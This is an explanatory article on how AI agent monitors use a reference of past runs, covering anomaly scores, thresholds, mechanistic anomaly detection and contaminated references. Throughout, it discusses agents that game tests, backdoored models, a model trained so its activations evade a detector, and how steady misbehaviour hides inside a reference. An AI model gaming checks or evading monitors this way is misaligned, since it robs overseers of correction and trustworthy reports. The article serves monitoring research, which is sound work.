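# Choosing and maintaining a known-good reference for AI behaviour monitors

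## What does a behaviour monitor compare an AI system with?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a payment system. At each step the model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool and reads the result. A run is the complete record of one task, from the first instruction to the last tool call; research papers often call it a "trajectory". A monitor is software that examines an AI system's actions, text or internal activity and raises alerts. To decide whether a run deserves an alert, the monitor has to compare it with something. Many monitors use a reference, which is a body of earlier behaviour that somebody has taken to be good and which many sources call the baseline.

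A coding agent might complete 1,000 tasks a day for a software company. Each task is a short request to fix a bug or add a feature. The agent reads the code, edits some files, runs the project's tests and submits the change. Even at five minutes per run, reading a day's output would take one person 83 hours, so the company would need more than ten people doing nothing else. Large developers have far more runs to check. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months and passed about 1,000 of them to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

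In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients to argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive. They also report that the share of agent tools that take direct action, such as editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent can therefore do more damage in a run that nobody reviews than it could in 2024.

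So software has to do the first reading. It can look for named faults, as the reviewer model in OpenAI's newer system does when it searches for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations, as NDTV Profit reported in *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026). An alert from such a monitor identifies the suspected fault, but somebody has to have thought of that fault beforehand. A written standard of conduct can widen the search beyond a list of faults. The alternative is to compare each run with a reference, which describes how acceptable runs look, and flag any run that differs greatly from it. In principle, this kind of monitor can catch a fault that nobody has imagined, but what it flags depends on the reference.

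### Measuring deviation, step by step

The company first collects a reference, such as the coding agent's 30,000 runs from its first month. It then decides which features of each run to record. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for agents built on language models, uses the sequence of tool calls with each tool's input and output. Operators can collect these at the network gateway, but they often can't access an agent's full prompts or internal reasoning.

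The next step turns the distance between a run and the reference into a number, the deviation score. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse about the simplest version there is. Each run becomes a list of numbers x, and the monitor averages the n runs in the reference:

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The deviation score of a new run x is its straight-line distance from that average, ‖x − c‖. The monitor flags the run if the score exceeds an alert threshold θ.

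Suppose the company records only two numbers per run, files edited and commands issued, and the average run has 3 and 12. A run with 4 files and 15 commands scores √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. A run with 3 files and 52 commands scores 40. A run with 3 files and 12 commands scores 0, even if one of those commands deletes a failing test. The score reflects only what the company chose to measure, so adjusting the threshold would not help the monitor detect the deletion.

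To set the threshold, the company first chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, the share of acceptable runs that the monitor flags. It might leave 2,000 of the 30,000 runs out of the average, score them, and set θ at the value that only the top 20 exceed. If the held-back runs are acceptable and future work resembles them, the false alarm rate is about 1%, or ten false alarms a day. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed bad runs. The reference determines both the average and the threshold, so misbehaviour in it can shift the average towards bad runs and also raise the threshold.

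People then review the alerts. If 2 of the day's 1,000 runs are bad and the monitor catches one of them, the reviewers receive eleven alerts, ten of them false. At a false alarm rate of 5%, they would receive about fifty alerts and still catch only one bad run. Academic papers have often treated such rates as acceptable. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, a critical review of network security research, quote a paper that described a false alarm rate of "only 4.6%". For the coding agent, that would mean 46 wasted reviews a day. Each review also takes time, because the reviewer has to know enough about the work to tell a defensible judgement call from a fault.

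### The origins in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers worked this out for human intruders decades before anyone deployed AI agents. The founding text is a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning. She proposed that a person exploiting a computer's weaknesses would use it abnormally, so a statistical profile of ordinary use, built from the machine's audit records, could expose the break-in. Denning did not say that these records must be free of attacks, but as Gates and Taylor point out, her method implies it, because otherwise the profile would include attacks in expected behaviour.

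Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, gave the idea a form simple enough to follow by hand. They watched system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. Their reference was a table of which calls follow which within a short window. One of their illustrations starts from this trace of normal behaviour:

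open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

With a window that looks three calls ahead, the table lists, for example, "read" and "getrlimit" as calls that can directly follow "open", and "mmap" as one that can come two places after it. If a new trace has "open" instead of "mmap" as its fourth call, the same window produces four pairs that are not in the table. A trace of length L with a look-ahead of k has k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. This trace has eight calls, so it has 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs, and its deviation score is the mismatch rate of 4/18, or 22%. The tests reported these scores but did not set an alert threshold.

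For a real program the differences were much smaller. The team built a reference for sendmail, a Unix mail program, by sending it 112 artificial messages that exercised as many of its normal functions as they could list. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 table entries. With a window of six calls, one successful break-in had a mismatch rate of 4.1% and another only 0.3%. The method worked because sendmail's normal behaviour was so repetitive that even 0.3% stood out. Forrest and colleagues expected the method to miss attacks that trigger only normal calls, such as stealing a file in the moment before a program restricts access to it.

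Because the team wrote the 112 messages themselves, they could be confident that the reference contained no attack. They could not be as confident about a reference collected from live use. In a follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) traced a printing program on working machines at two universities and asked how anyone could know that no intruder was active during the collection. The only attack they knew of against the program required 1,000 print jobs in quick succession, and the system never handled more than 200 in a day, so they would have noticed it. They conceded that this ruled out only that attack.

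Their general advice was to watch the live system very carefully during collection, or to collect in an isolated environment and accept that some normal behaviour will be missing. Both options also apply to AI agents. Isolation keeps human intruders out, but if the coding agent itself misbehaves, the reference will still include that misbehaviour.

### How well the approach has worked

Gates and Taylor observed that very few of the many anomaly detectors developed in security research had come into wide use. They attributed this to assumptions that researchers had carried over from single computers to networks. They listed nine, including that attacks look unusual, that unusual activity is malicious, that attack-free data is available and that traffic does not change over time.

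For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. An AI security engineer who had worked in detection operations said of generic anomaly detection on servers and browsers that "we never really succeeded at that", and that human-curated signatures of known threats had worked better. An AI safety researcher considered anomaly detection the best available approach to threats nobody has seen before, but acknowledged that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal behaviour.

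These are individuals' judgements rather than measured comparisons, and they are compatible. Signatures work better on familiar attacks, which take up most of a security team's time. The case for measuring deviation rests on unfamiliar attacks, for which there is less evidence because, according to the study, there has been no confirmed fully autonomous rogue AI attack to test against. An agent inside a company also has legitimate access to its tools, so there may be no break-in for a signature to match.

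Results on agents' own runs are recent. *TrajAD* (2026) altered gold-standard runs to create faulty versions, then trained a detector on both. General-purpose models struggled to identify the faulty runs, and the trained detector was better at both noticing faults and locating them. The experiment started with runs already known to be correct, which operators usually don't have.

### What "known-good" claims

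Engineers often call a trusted reference "known-good", which combines two claims that need separate evidence. "Known" means that the reference's origin is recorded. For the coding agent, somebody should be able to say which version of the model produced the runs, between which dates, on which kinds of task, and who or what selected them. "Good" means that the runs meet a standard outside the monitored system, such as the judgement of a reviewer who read the change or a set of tests that the agent could not edit. A month of carefully dated logs is not known-good if nobody has examined them, and neither is a folder of approved runs if nobody remembers which model version produced them.

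How often a behaviour occurs does not show whether it is acceptable. Gates and Taylor describe a network detector whose designers built their clean data from connection patterns that recurred on three different days, because they assumed attacks would not persist. An agent that skipped the same required step every day would pass that filter. Rare behaviour, in turn, is not necessarily a fault. Hofmeyr and colleagues investigated several of their false alarms and found unusual circumstances behind each. In some of them, such as a job too large for the disk, the program was behaving as written, but the operator would still want to know. What counts as bad also depends on local policy, which cannot be inferred from frequency. Gates and Taylor give the example of file-sharing traffic, which a military network may forbid and a university may regard as ordinary.

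One way a reference can fail is by containing misbehaviour. Suppose a monitor uses a coding agent's first month of runs as its reference, and the agent has been rewriting failing tests since its first day. The reference then includes those runs, so later runs of the same kind can score as ordinary. How much the monitor misses depends on how common the bad runs were in the reference and how the monitor computes its scores.

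A reference can also fail to cover the system's current work. The two universities ran the same printing program on the same operating system, yet only 141 short call sequences appeared in both references, 40% of one and 29% of the other. With a reference of 700 print jobs, Hofmeyr and colleagues measured about one false alarm per 100 jobs, and doubling the reference halved the rate. If the software company starts giving its agent database migrations, which the first month never included, acceptable runs may trigger dozens of alerts, and the reviewers will have no examples of a good migration to compare them with.

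Finally, the reference can change over time. Forrest and colleagues did not allow for changes in their definition of normal, which suited a mail program with fixed code. Most monitored systems do change, so operators retrain their monitors regularly, and Kloft and Laskov warn that the new data is usually not verified. Suppose the company recomputes its reference every week from the previous week's runs, and the share of runs in which the coding agent skips the full test suite rises by one percentage point a week. Each week looks almost the same as the last, but an agent that began by skipping the tests in 2% of its runs skips them in 54% a year later.

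## Can a system's own successful runs serve as the reference?

The most common way to keep bad runs out of a reference is to admit only runs whose results somebody has verified. The software company could add a run only after the change it produced passes tests that the coding agent cannot edit. Researchers call verified runs like these "trusted runs". The company would not have to collect or label examples of misbehaviour to build this reference.

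A company that can verify results still has a use for such a monitor. It learns about some errors late, such as a wrong refund that a customer notices only at the end of the month. Other work, such as advice on which database to buy, has no test. In both cases the monitor has to judge runs that the company can't check, or can't check yet, based on runs that it could check.

### Measuring distance from successful runs

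*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tried this on silent failures, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished without producing an error. The agents worked on τ-bench, a benchmark where a language model serves a simulated airline or shop customer by reading and changing database records. A run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state, whatever the agent told the customer.

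The detector reads the agent's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Just before the agent acts at step t, the detector records the activations of the model's final layer as a list h_t. For Llama-3.1-8B, the small open model behind the main results, this list has d = 4,096 numbers. Over all the steps of the trusted runs, the detector computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number. The score of a new step is

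z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖₂ / √d

The formula calculates how many standard deviations each activation lies from its mean, then takes a kind of average (the root mean square) of the results. An ordinary step scores about 1. If a step had only four activations, lying 3, −4, 1 and 2 standard deviations from their means, it would score √(9 + 16 + 1 + 4)/√4, or about 2.7.

A run's score is the largest z_t among its steps, so twenty ordinary steps can't dilute one strange one, as they would if the detector averaged the run into a single point. Naagarajan and Streif chose this rule in advance and kept it, although it was the best or joint best of four rules on only 3 of 13 datasets. On the arithmetic tasks, averaging the three highest steps usually worked better.

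The detector sets the alert threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the trusted runs' scores, where α is the acceptable false alarm rate (10% in the main experiments). The full version of the detector adds two signals: whether a tool returned an error, and how far the run's text lies from the text of trusted runs. An operator without access to activations can use those two signals alone.

### What the detector caught

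The main test had 660 runs, of which 64 succeeded. The detector scored each successful run against a reference built from the other 63, because including a run in its own reference would make it look closer to that reference than it should. The results use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

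| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations from trusted runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated tool calls and text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of text from trusted runs | 0.551 |
| Another language model's estimate that the run failed | 0.433 |

Activations did best, but a simple step count, which needs no reference, came fairly close. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the activation score that transcript length could predict, its AUROC fell to 0.679. Text similarity depended heavily on which model played the customer. It scored 0.805 with GPT-4o and 0.547 with a local open model, while the activation score hardly changed, so a text reference evidently describes the agent's customers as well as the agent.

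The hardest cases were failures in which no tool had returned an error. On 73 such failures and 62 successes, the activation detector had an AUROC of 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720), only slightly better than guessing.

Even with the higher figures, reviewers would get many false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the version with all three signals caught 63% of failures in an earlier set of 165 runs. If 10 of the coding agent's 1,000 daily runs failed, reviewers would get about 6 correct alerts and 99 false ones at the same rates. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace the review.

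These experiments also measured failure, not misbehaviour. The agent put the goal out of reach in only 66 of the 596 failed runs. In the others it stopped while the goal was still attainable, often by handing the customer to a human. An agent that pursues a forbidden goal competently may never show this pattern, and Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge that subtle harmful actions may need different signals. A reference made only of successes could also cause false alarms. A coding agent that lacks a permission, says so and stops has behaved well, but its run has failed and may lie far from that reference.

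### How many trusted runs are enough?

The detector has to estimate a mean and a standard deviation for each activation, and these estimates improve as the number of trusted runs N grows. Naagarajan and Streif argue that, with probability 1 − δ, the error in a run's score is at most of the order of

√(log(d/δ) / N)

Quadrupling the number of runs therefore halves the error, while the number of activations affects it only logarithmically. AUROC is less sensitive to error than the scores are, because it changes only when an error reverses the order of a good run and a bad run. By this argument, guaranteeing an AUROC within η of its ideal value takes about log(d/δ)/η² runs. With d = 4,096 and both δ and η at 0.05, that is 11.3/0.0025, or roughly 4,500 runs.

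In practice, the detector needed far fewer runs. On the earlier set, which had 21 successes, AUROC was 0.842 with all 21 in the reference and 0.803 with three. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the reference included successful runs that it was then used to score. On arithmetic problems, AUROC barely changed after about ten runs. Naagarajan and Streif estimate that an operator needs 10 to 20 runs. They treat their formula as a guide to how the error shrinks, not as a way to calculate that number.

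That number is enough to rank runs, but setting a threshold takes more runs. With 64 trusted runs, a 10% threshold depends on the six highest scores, and because of sampling error the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 18%. Twenty runs are too few to set a 1% threshold, because each run is 5% of the reference. The software company's 2,000 held-back runs would put the actual rate for a 1% target between about 0.6% and 1.5%. These estimates assume that the trusted runs are a fair sample of acceptable work.

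Successful runs can also be scarce. Naagarajan and Streif judged that only the Llama-3.1 family succeeded often enough on τ-bench to supply a reference. Qwen2.5-7B completed 3 of its first 50 airline runs, and 55 more runs added only 3 successes. At that rate, it would have needed about a thousand runs to match Llama's 64 successes. The airline domain has only 50 distinct tasks, so many of Qwen's successes would probably have been repeats of the few tasks it could do. Mistral-Small-24B succeeded in 20 of 50 runs in a side experiment, but the activation detector's AUROC there was 0.64, with an interval that included 0.5.

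To test other model families properly, the study switched to school arithmetic, where the larger models solved about 80% of the problems. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across four models. A capable coding agent would produce 64 successes in a few hours, so its operator is more likely to lack successes in particular kinds of work, such as difficult database migrations that the agent attempts once a month.

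### Looking for unusual internal reasons

A run can succeed for the wrong reason. A coding agent might pass a test because it fixed the bug, or because it wrote code that detects the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a research programme that tries to tell such cases apart by checking whether the system's internal computation produced the output in the usual way.

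In a research agenda on the forum LessWrong, Erik Jenner describes a detector that is given a model and a trusted set of inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be "normal". The detector must then sort a stream of untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous. Hoped-for uses include catching an AI that tampers with the measurements people use to judge it, and catching one that has behaved well only while it lacked the power to do otherwise. In the second case, the AI would act because it believes it can now succeed, a reason absent from every trusted example. Jenner concedes that nobody has an accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one may be the largest part of the problem.

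Many detectors in this field use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how measurements vary together:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of measurements for a new example, μ is the mean over the trusted set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of measurements rises and falls together. Suppose the coding agent's trusted runs edit 3 files and issue 12 commands on average, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The two counts have a correlation of 0.9 because larger changes need more commands. A run with 4 files and 16 commands and a run with 4 files and 8 commands both lie one standard deviation from each mean, so the formula for z_t gives each a score of 1. Their Mahalanobis distances, however, are 1.0 and 4.5 respectively. The second run stands out because the agent edited more files than usual with fewer commands, perhaps by skipping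 the tests.

The extra sensitivity requires more data. For 4,096 activations, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If the trusted set has fewer examples than measurements, Σ has no inverse, and researchers have to simplify the matrix or use fewer measurements.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created the field's standard test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. For addition, Bob's rule raised the first digit of the sum by one, so 21 + 32 became 63. On other tasks, the faulty rule often gave the right answer, so a model could give the same output for different reasons. The trusted set contained only Alice prompts with questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. The detector then had to distinguish Bob prompts from Alice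 prompts on hard questions.

Mallen and colleagues kept the covariance matrix small by using only one number per layer of the network, the output of a simple classifier trained to predict whether the answer was true. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95 and were close to perfect on most tasks where the model had clearly learned two ways of answering.

The result was less impressive than it looked because a detector could get every case right just by noticing which name was in the prompt, as EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, pointed out in a later blog post. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They used four of the Alice-like names in the trusted set and kept the other twelve for the test. With Mahalanobis distance on activations,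 the average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Those averages combine results that varied widely between tasks. On five kinds of arithmetic, Llama's average across all the detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97. It was only 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging the sentiment of reviews, although Llama had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on both tasks. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. Adding more detectors of the same kind would not have helped much, because two other methods that read activations succeeded and failed in nearly the same cases as Mahalanobis distance, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99.

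### Comparing what two answers depend on

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares a new answer with trusted ones without measuring activations. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. After each change, it records how improbable the trusted answers and the original model's new answer are under the altered model. If two answers depend on the same internal mechanism, changes that make one less probable should do the same to the other. The score is the average correlation between the new answer's record and those of the trusted answers, and the method treats a low score as a sign of an unusual mechanism.

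Most of the tests used backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. On the small language model Gemma 2 2B, the two methods had these AUROCs:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, in a model trained to make its activations look normal | 0.660 | 1.000 |

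The last row matters most for monitoring because it shows that training can hide misbehaviour from a reference made of activations without changing the behaviour. The training in that experiment targeted a Mahalanobis detector, however, so it does not show how well functional attribution would detect misbehaviour in a model trained to evade it.

The method is slow. With 1,000 changes to the weights, it took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while methods that read Gemma's activations took a tenth of a second. At 26 seconds each, 1,000 single answers would take one processor more than seven hours, and an agent's run contains many answers. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster monitor first and using theirs only on the cases it flags.

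It seems to need few trusted examples, but it also uses other clean data. In one image-classification test, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 brought only small gains. The process that changes the weights used another 2,500 clean images.

### When only the easy tasks have trusted runs

People can verify easy tasks more readily than hard ones, so a reference made of verified successes tends to contain mostly easy tasks. Mallen and colleagues therefore built their reference from easy questions and tested it on hard ones. Keenan and colleagues used functional attribution to separate Alice from Bob perfectly on arithmetic, but their reference and test questions were equally difficult, so their result doesn't show whether a reference made of easy tasks works on hard ones.

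Difficulty can look like an anomaly. When EleutherAI plotted a model's activations on the population questions, Alice's answers separated from Bob's along one direction, but Alice's hard questions also separated from her easy ones along another. An anomaly score based on distance from the easy questions combines both differences. The science questions that Johnston and colleagues used had an extreme, accidental shift between easy and hard. The correct label was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, and the average AUROC for Mistral was 0.52.

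A monitor can have a high AUROC on hard runs and still raise many false alarms, because AUROC compares the scores of bad and acceptable hard runs without using the threshold. Suppose acceptable easy runs have scores that average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A 1% false alarm rate on these runs puts the threshold at 1.23. If acceptable hard runs average 1.2 and bad hard runs average 1.5, with the same spread, the AUROC on hard runs is 0.98, but the monitor flags 37% of the acceptable ones. Mallen and colleagues noted in 2023 that choosing a threshold could be difficult for this reason.

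The company could set a separate threshold for hard tasks, but only if it had enough runs on such tasks that it knew were acceptable. For the coding agent, that might mean paying senior engineers to review a few hundred difficult changes from start to finish. If the hard tasks also involve new tools, the company may need to re-estimate the whole detector, not just its threshold.

### When a good result comes from bad means

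Verifying a run's result doesn't verify how the agent reached it. An airline agent can leave the database in the right state without asking the customer to confirm the change. A database check will pass that run, and the reference will then include a skipped confirmation as part of normal work.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success" and measures how common it is. The usual score U is 1 if the task ends correctly and 0 otherwise. The study multiplies it by six further checks, each of which is also 1 or 0:

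U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

Four of the checks cover procedure, and the other two test whether the agent followed the user's intent and answered the user's questions. A single failed check brings the score to zero. By this standard, 76% of a Mistral model's successes on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks were corrupt. For GPT-5 the figure was about 27%. In some of these runs the agent may only have left a question unanswered, so the figures may overstate the share that broke a serious rule. Still, at GPT-5's rate, a reference of 30,000 successful runs would contain about 8,100 that an operator might not want to imitate.

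*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs that had earned a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The system's protocol did not allow an agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same message. Breaches of this rule accounted for 449 of 723 violations, spread across 128 of 140 runs by Claude. The breach is minor and need not change the result. But if nine in ten reference runs contain it, a monitor may score the few compliant runs as slightly odd.

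Selecting runs by their results can even raise the share of bad ones. Suppose the coding agent games the tests in 10% of its runs and passes 95% of the time when it does, while its honest attempts pass 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 runs, 95 gamed and 540 honest ones pass, so gamed runs make up 15% of the reference, compared with 10% of all runs. This effect grows as the tasks become harder to solve honestly.

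An operator can add procedural checks before admitting a run to the reference, but this makes the reference smaller. If 76% of 64 successful runs failed the checks, 15 would remain. That might still be enough to rank new runs, but a 10% threshold would depend on only one or two of the 15.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is more demanding still. Keenan and colleagues state that their method requires examples with trustworthy mechanisms as well as trustworthy outputs. The researchers could easily meet this requirement in their experiments because they had planted the anomaly themselves and could leave it out of the trusted set. An operator does not know which of a deployed agent's successes to leave out. If the code that games the tests produced many of the verified successes, its mechanism is one of the usual reasons for the agent's success, and a detector that looks for unusual reasons has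 no basis for flagging it.

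## What happens if the system was misaligned from the start?

A system is misaligned if it is disposed to act against what its developers or users intend. Suppose the coding agent has rewritten failing tests in 5% of its runs since its first day, and nobody has noticed. A reference made from its first month then contains about 1,500 such runs out of 30,000. Statisticians call this contamination and write the contaminated share as ε, here 5%.

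### Why a test for change finds nothing

Write G for the distribution of acceptable runs and B for the distribution of bad ones. The reference R is a mixture of the two:

R = (1 − ε)G + εB

Once the monitor is in service, some share ε′ of the runs will be bad. If the tasks stay the same, the deployed agent's runs follow

D = (1 − ε′)G + ε′B

and the difference between deployment and reference is

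D − R = (ε′ − ε)(B − G)

A test for change can therefore detect a change in the share of bad runs, but not the share itself. If the share hasn't changed (ε′ = ε), the difference is zero for every feature the company could measure. A larger reference doesn't help, since it only describes the same mixture more precisely.

Suppose the company compares each week's runs with the reference, using a statistical check that gives a false alarm in 5% of weeks. It will get two or three alarms a year whether the agent has never changed a test or has rewritten tests in every run since the first day.

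### The most that a monitor can catch

Scoring runs one at a time works a little better, because bad runs may look unusual beside the good ones in the same reference. But the alert threshold limits how many of them the monitor can flag. The company sets the threshold so that a share α of the reference runs exceed it. If f is the share of good runs above the threshold and d is the share of bad runs above it, then

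α = (1 − ε)f + εd

Solving for d gives

d = (α − (1 − ε)f)/ε ≤ α/ε

The monitor reaches this cap only when f = 0, which means that every run it flags is bad.

With α = 1% and ε = 5%, the agent's 1,000 daily runs include 50 bad ones, and the monitor raises 10 alerts. Even if the score ranks every bad run above every good one (an AUROC of 1), those alerts catch at most 20% of the bad runs. The other 40 fall below the threshold because the company set it using data that included similar bad runs.

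In practice, the scores of good and bad runs overlap, which makes things worse. Suppose good runs score 0 on average and bad runs score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. A clean reference would put the 1% threshold at 2.33, and the monitor would catch 37% of the bad runs. The contaminated reference moves the threshold to about 2.95, and the monitor catches 17%. Between eight and nine of the ten daily alerts are correct, so a company that judged the monitor by how many of its alerts were correct would think the monitor was working very well.

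The cap disappears once α is at least as large as ε. The company could flag 5% of runs instead of 1%, but that would produce 50 alerts a day, and it would need to know ε to choose the percentage.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied the same effect for a common way of setting thresholds. Their method gives each new item a p-value based on its rank among n reference items:

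p = (1 + number of reference items that score at least as high) / (1 + n)

The monitor flags a run if its p-value is at or below the threshold α. In the company's 2,000 held-back runs, about 100 would be bad. If the score ranks every bad run as more suspicious than every good one, a new bad run that lands in the middle of those 100 has a p-value of 51/2,001, or 2.5%, so a monitor with a 1% threshold would miss it. Against the 1,900 good runs alone, its p-value would be 0.05%, and the monitor would flag it.

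On six sets of images, with a target false alarm rate of 1% and 5% contamination, the actual rate was 0.4%, and a clean reference caught almost twice as many outliers. With 1% contamination, the clean reference caught about 17% more, as expected when the target is at least as high as the contamination rate. Bashari and colleagues also proved that contamination lowers the false alarm rate whenever the outliers in the reference tend to score higher than the good items. A low false alarm rate is therefore weak evidence that a reference is clean.

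### What contamination did to network detectors

Contamination can damage the scores as well as the threshold. Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* by adding known attacks to the training data of several detectors. The added attacks came from the same collections as the test attacks, so the setup resembles an agent that keeps repeating the faults in its reference.

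They reported F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. A detector with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%.

The table gives F1 as a percentage, averaged over 20 repetitions, on two datasets of simulated traffic. KDDCUP is about 20 years old, and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is more recent.

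| Detector | KDDCUP, clean | KDDCUP, 12% attacks | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, clean | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 12% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGMM | 93.8 | 40.7 | 41.7 | 15.9 |
| Plain autoencoder | 93.8 | 69.9 | 60.2 | 23.4 |
| DAE-LR | 94.7 | 93.3 | 63.0 | 42.0 |
| DUAD-LR | 97.6 | 91.0 | 67.5 | 43.7 |
| DSEBM | 96.7 | 92.5 | 32.9 | 31.8 |

DAGMM estimates how dense the training data are in each region and flags items in sparse regions. When attacks enter the training data, they make their own region denser, and some normal traffic looks sparse by comparison. At 12% contamination on KDDCUP, DAGMM flagged 39% of the attacks, and 43% of its alerts were correct.

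An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each item and then reconstructs it, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unusual item. If the training data contains attacks, the network learns to reconstruct them too. DAE-LR adds a penalty that pulls the compressed items towards a common centre, which leaves the attacks more scattered. DUAD-LR also groups the training data repeatedly and keeps only the compact groups. Both held up well on KDDCUP, as did DSEBM, which learns to assign high "energy" to unusual items.

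On the newer data, DAE-LR and DUAD-LR lost about a third of their F1. DSEBM's score hardly changed, but it was already poor. Nkashama and colleagues attribute the generally weak results to attacks that overlap with normal traffic. Misbehaviour by an AI agent may be closer to this harder case, since the agent uses the same tools and permissions for good and bad work.

These figures are also better than an operator would get. The experimenters chose each threshold to maximise F1 on labelled test data, so the α/ε cap did not apply. A company with no labelled attacks would have both the damaged score and the raised threshold.

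### Cleaning the reference

Deleting the highest-scoring runs to clear bad ones from the reference also removes some good ones, so the monitor then raises too many false alarms. When Bashari and colleagues removed the top 5% of scores from references with 5% contamination, the false alarm rate rose to 3.6%, against a target of 1%. At that rate, the company would get about 34 false alarms a day instead of ten.

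More careful methods reduce the influence of suspicious items in stages. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, train a detector on everything, score every item and give each a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(a(s − m)))

where s is the item's score, m is the median score and a controls how sharply the weight falls. An item at the median gets a weight of ½, while very high scorers get almost 0 and very low scorers almost 1. The detector then trains again with these weights, and the cycle repeats.

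Other methods need an estimate of ε, though errors in that estimate may matter less than one would expect. *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues, 2024) tested three simple detectors on six datasets using wrong values of ε. Accuracy mostly held up, although all three detectors lost accuracy on credit card fraud.

*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that does not need the estimate. The method trains an autoencoder for only ten rounds, while the reconstructions are still unstable. After each round, it measures how similar each item is to its reconstruction and records the change from the previous round. Each item's score is the standard deviation of these changes. A conventional outlier detector then looks for scores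 in sparsely populated regions, and the method deletes the corresponding items.

Across eight detectors and ten datasets, the method improved F1 by an average of 11.2% and kept at least 90% of the good items. It performed poorly once contamination exceeded about 23%, and it also deleted items from clean data. Most of the good items it wrongly removed were in or near sparse regions. For the coding agent, those might be the rare database migrations, which are the most important items to keep in the reference.

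All these methods rely on bad examples being rare and unlike the rest. That is reasonable for a burst of faulty sensor readings or a single break-in during collection, but it can fail when the agent has a steady disposition to misbehave. If the agent handles awkward tests the same way every time, its 1,500 bad runs form a compact group, and their density doesn't mark them as bad. They may even be more regular than honest debugging, which varies more. If more than half of the runs are bad, the median run is bad too, and the weighting formula can suppress the honest minority.

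Human labels can provide information that the reference data lack. Bashari and colleagues asked annotators to label only the 50 highest-scoring items, then removed only the confirmed outliers. With 5% contamination and a target false alarm rate of 1%, this caught 79% more outliers than the untreated reference did, without exceeding the target.

In the company's best case, where the score ranks perfectly, reviewers would confirm that the top 50 of the 2,000 held-back runs were bad. Removing them would raise the cap on detection from 20% to about 70%, and reviewing a second batch of 50 would catch the remaining bad runs. But if the detector scores rewriting tests as ordinary, the top 50 may all be honest runs on difficult bugs. The reviewers also have to recognise a rewritten test as a fault.

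### When the misbehaviour begins matters

Whether deviation can reveal misalignment depends on what the agent did while the company was collecting the reference.

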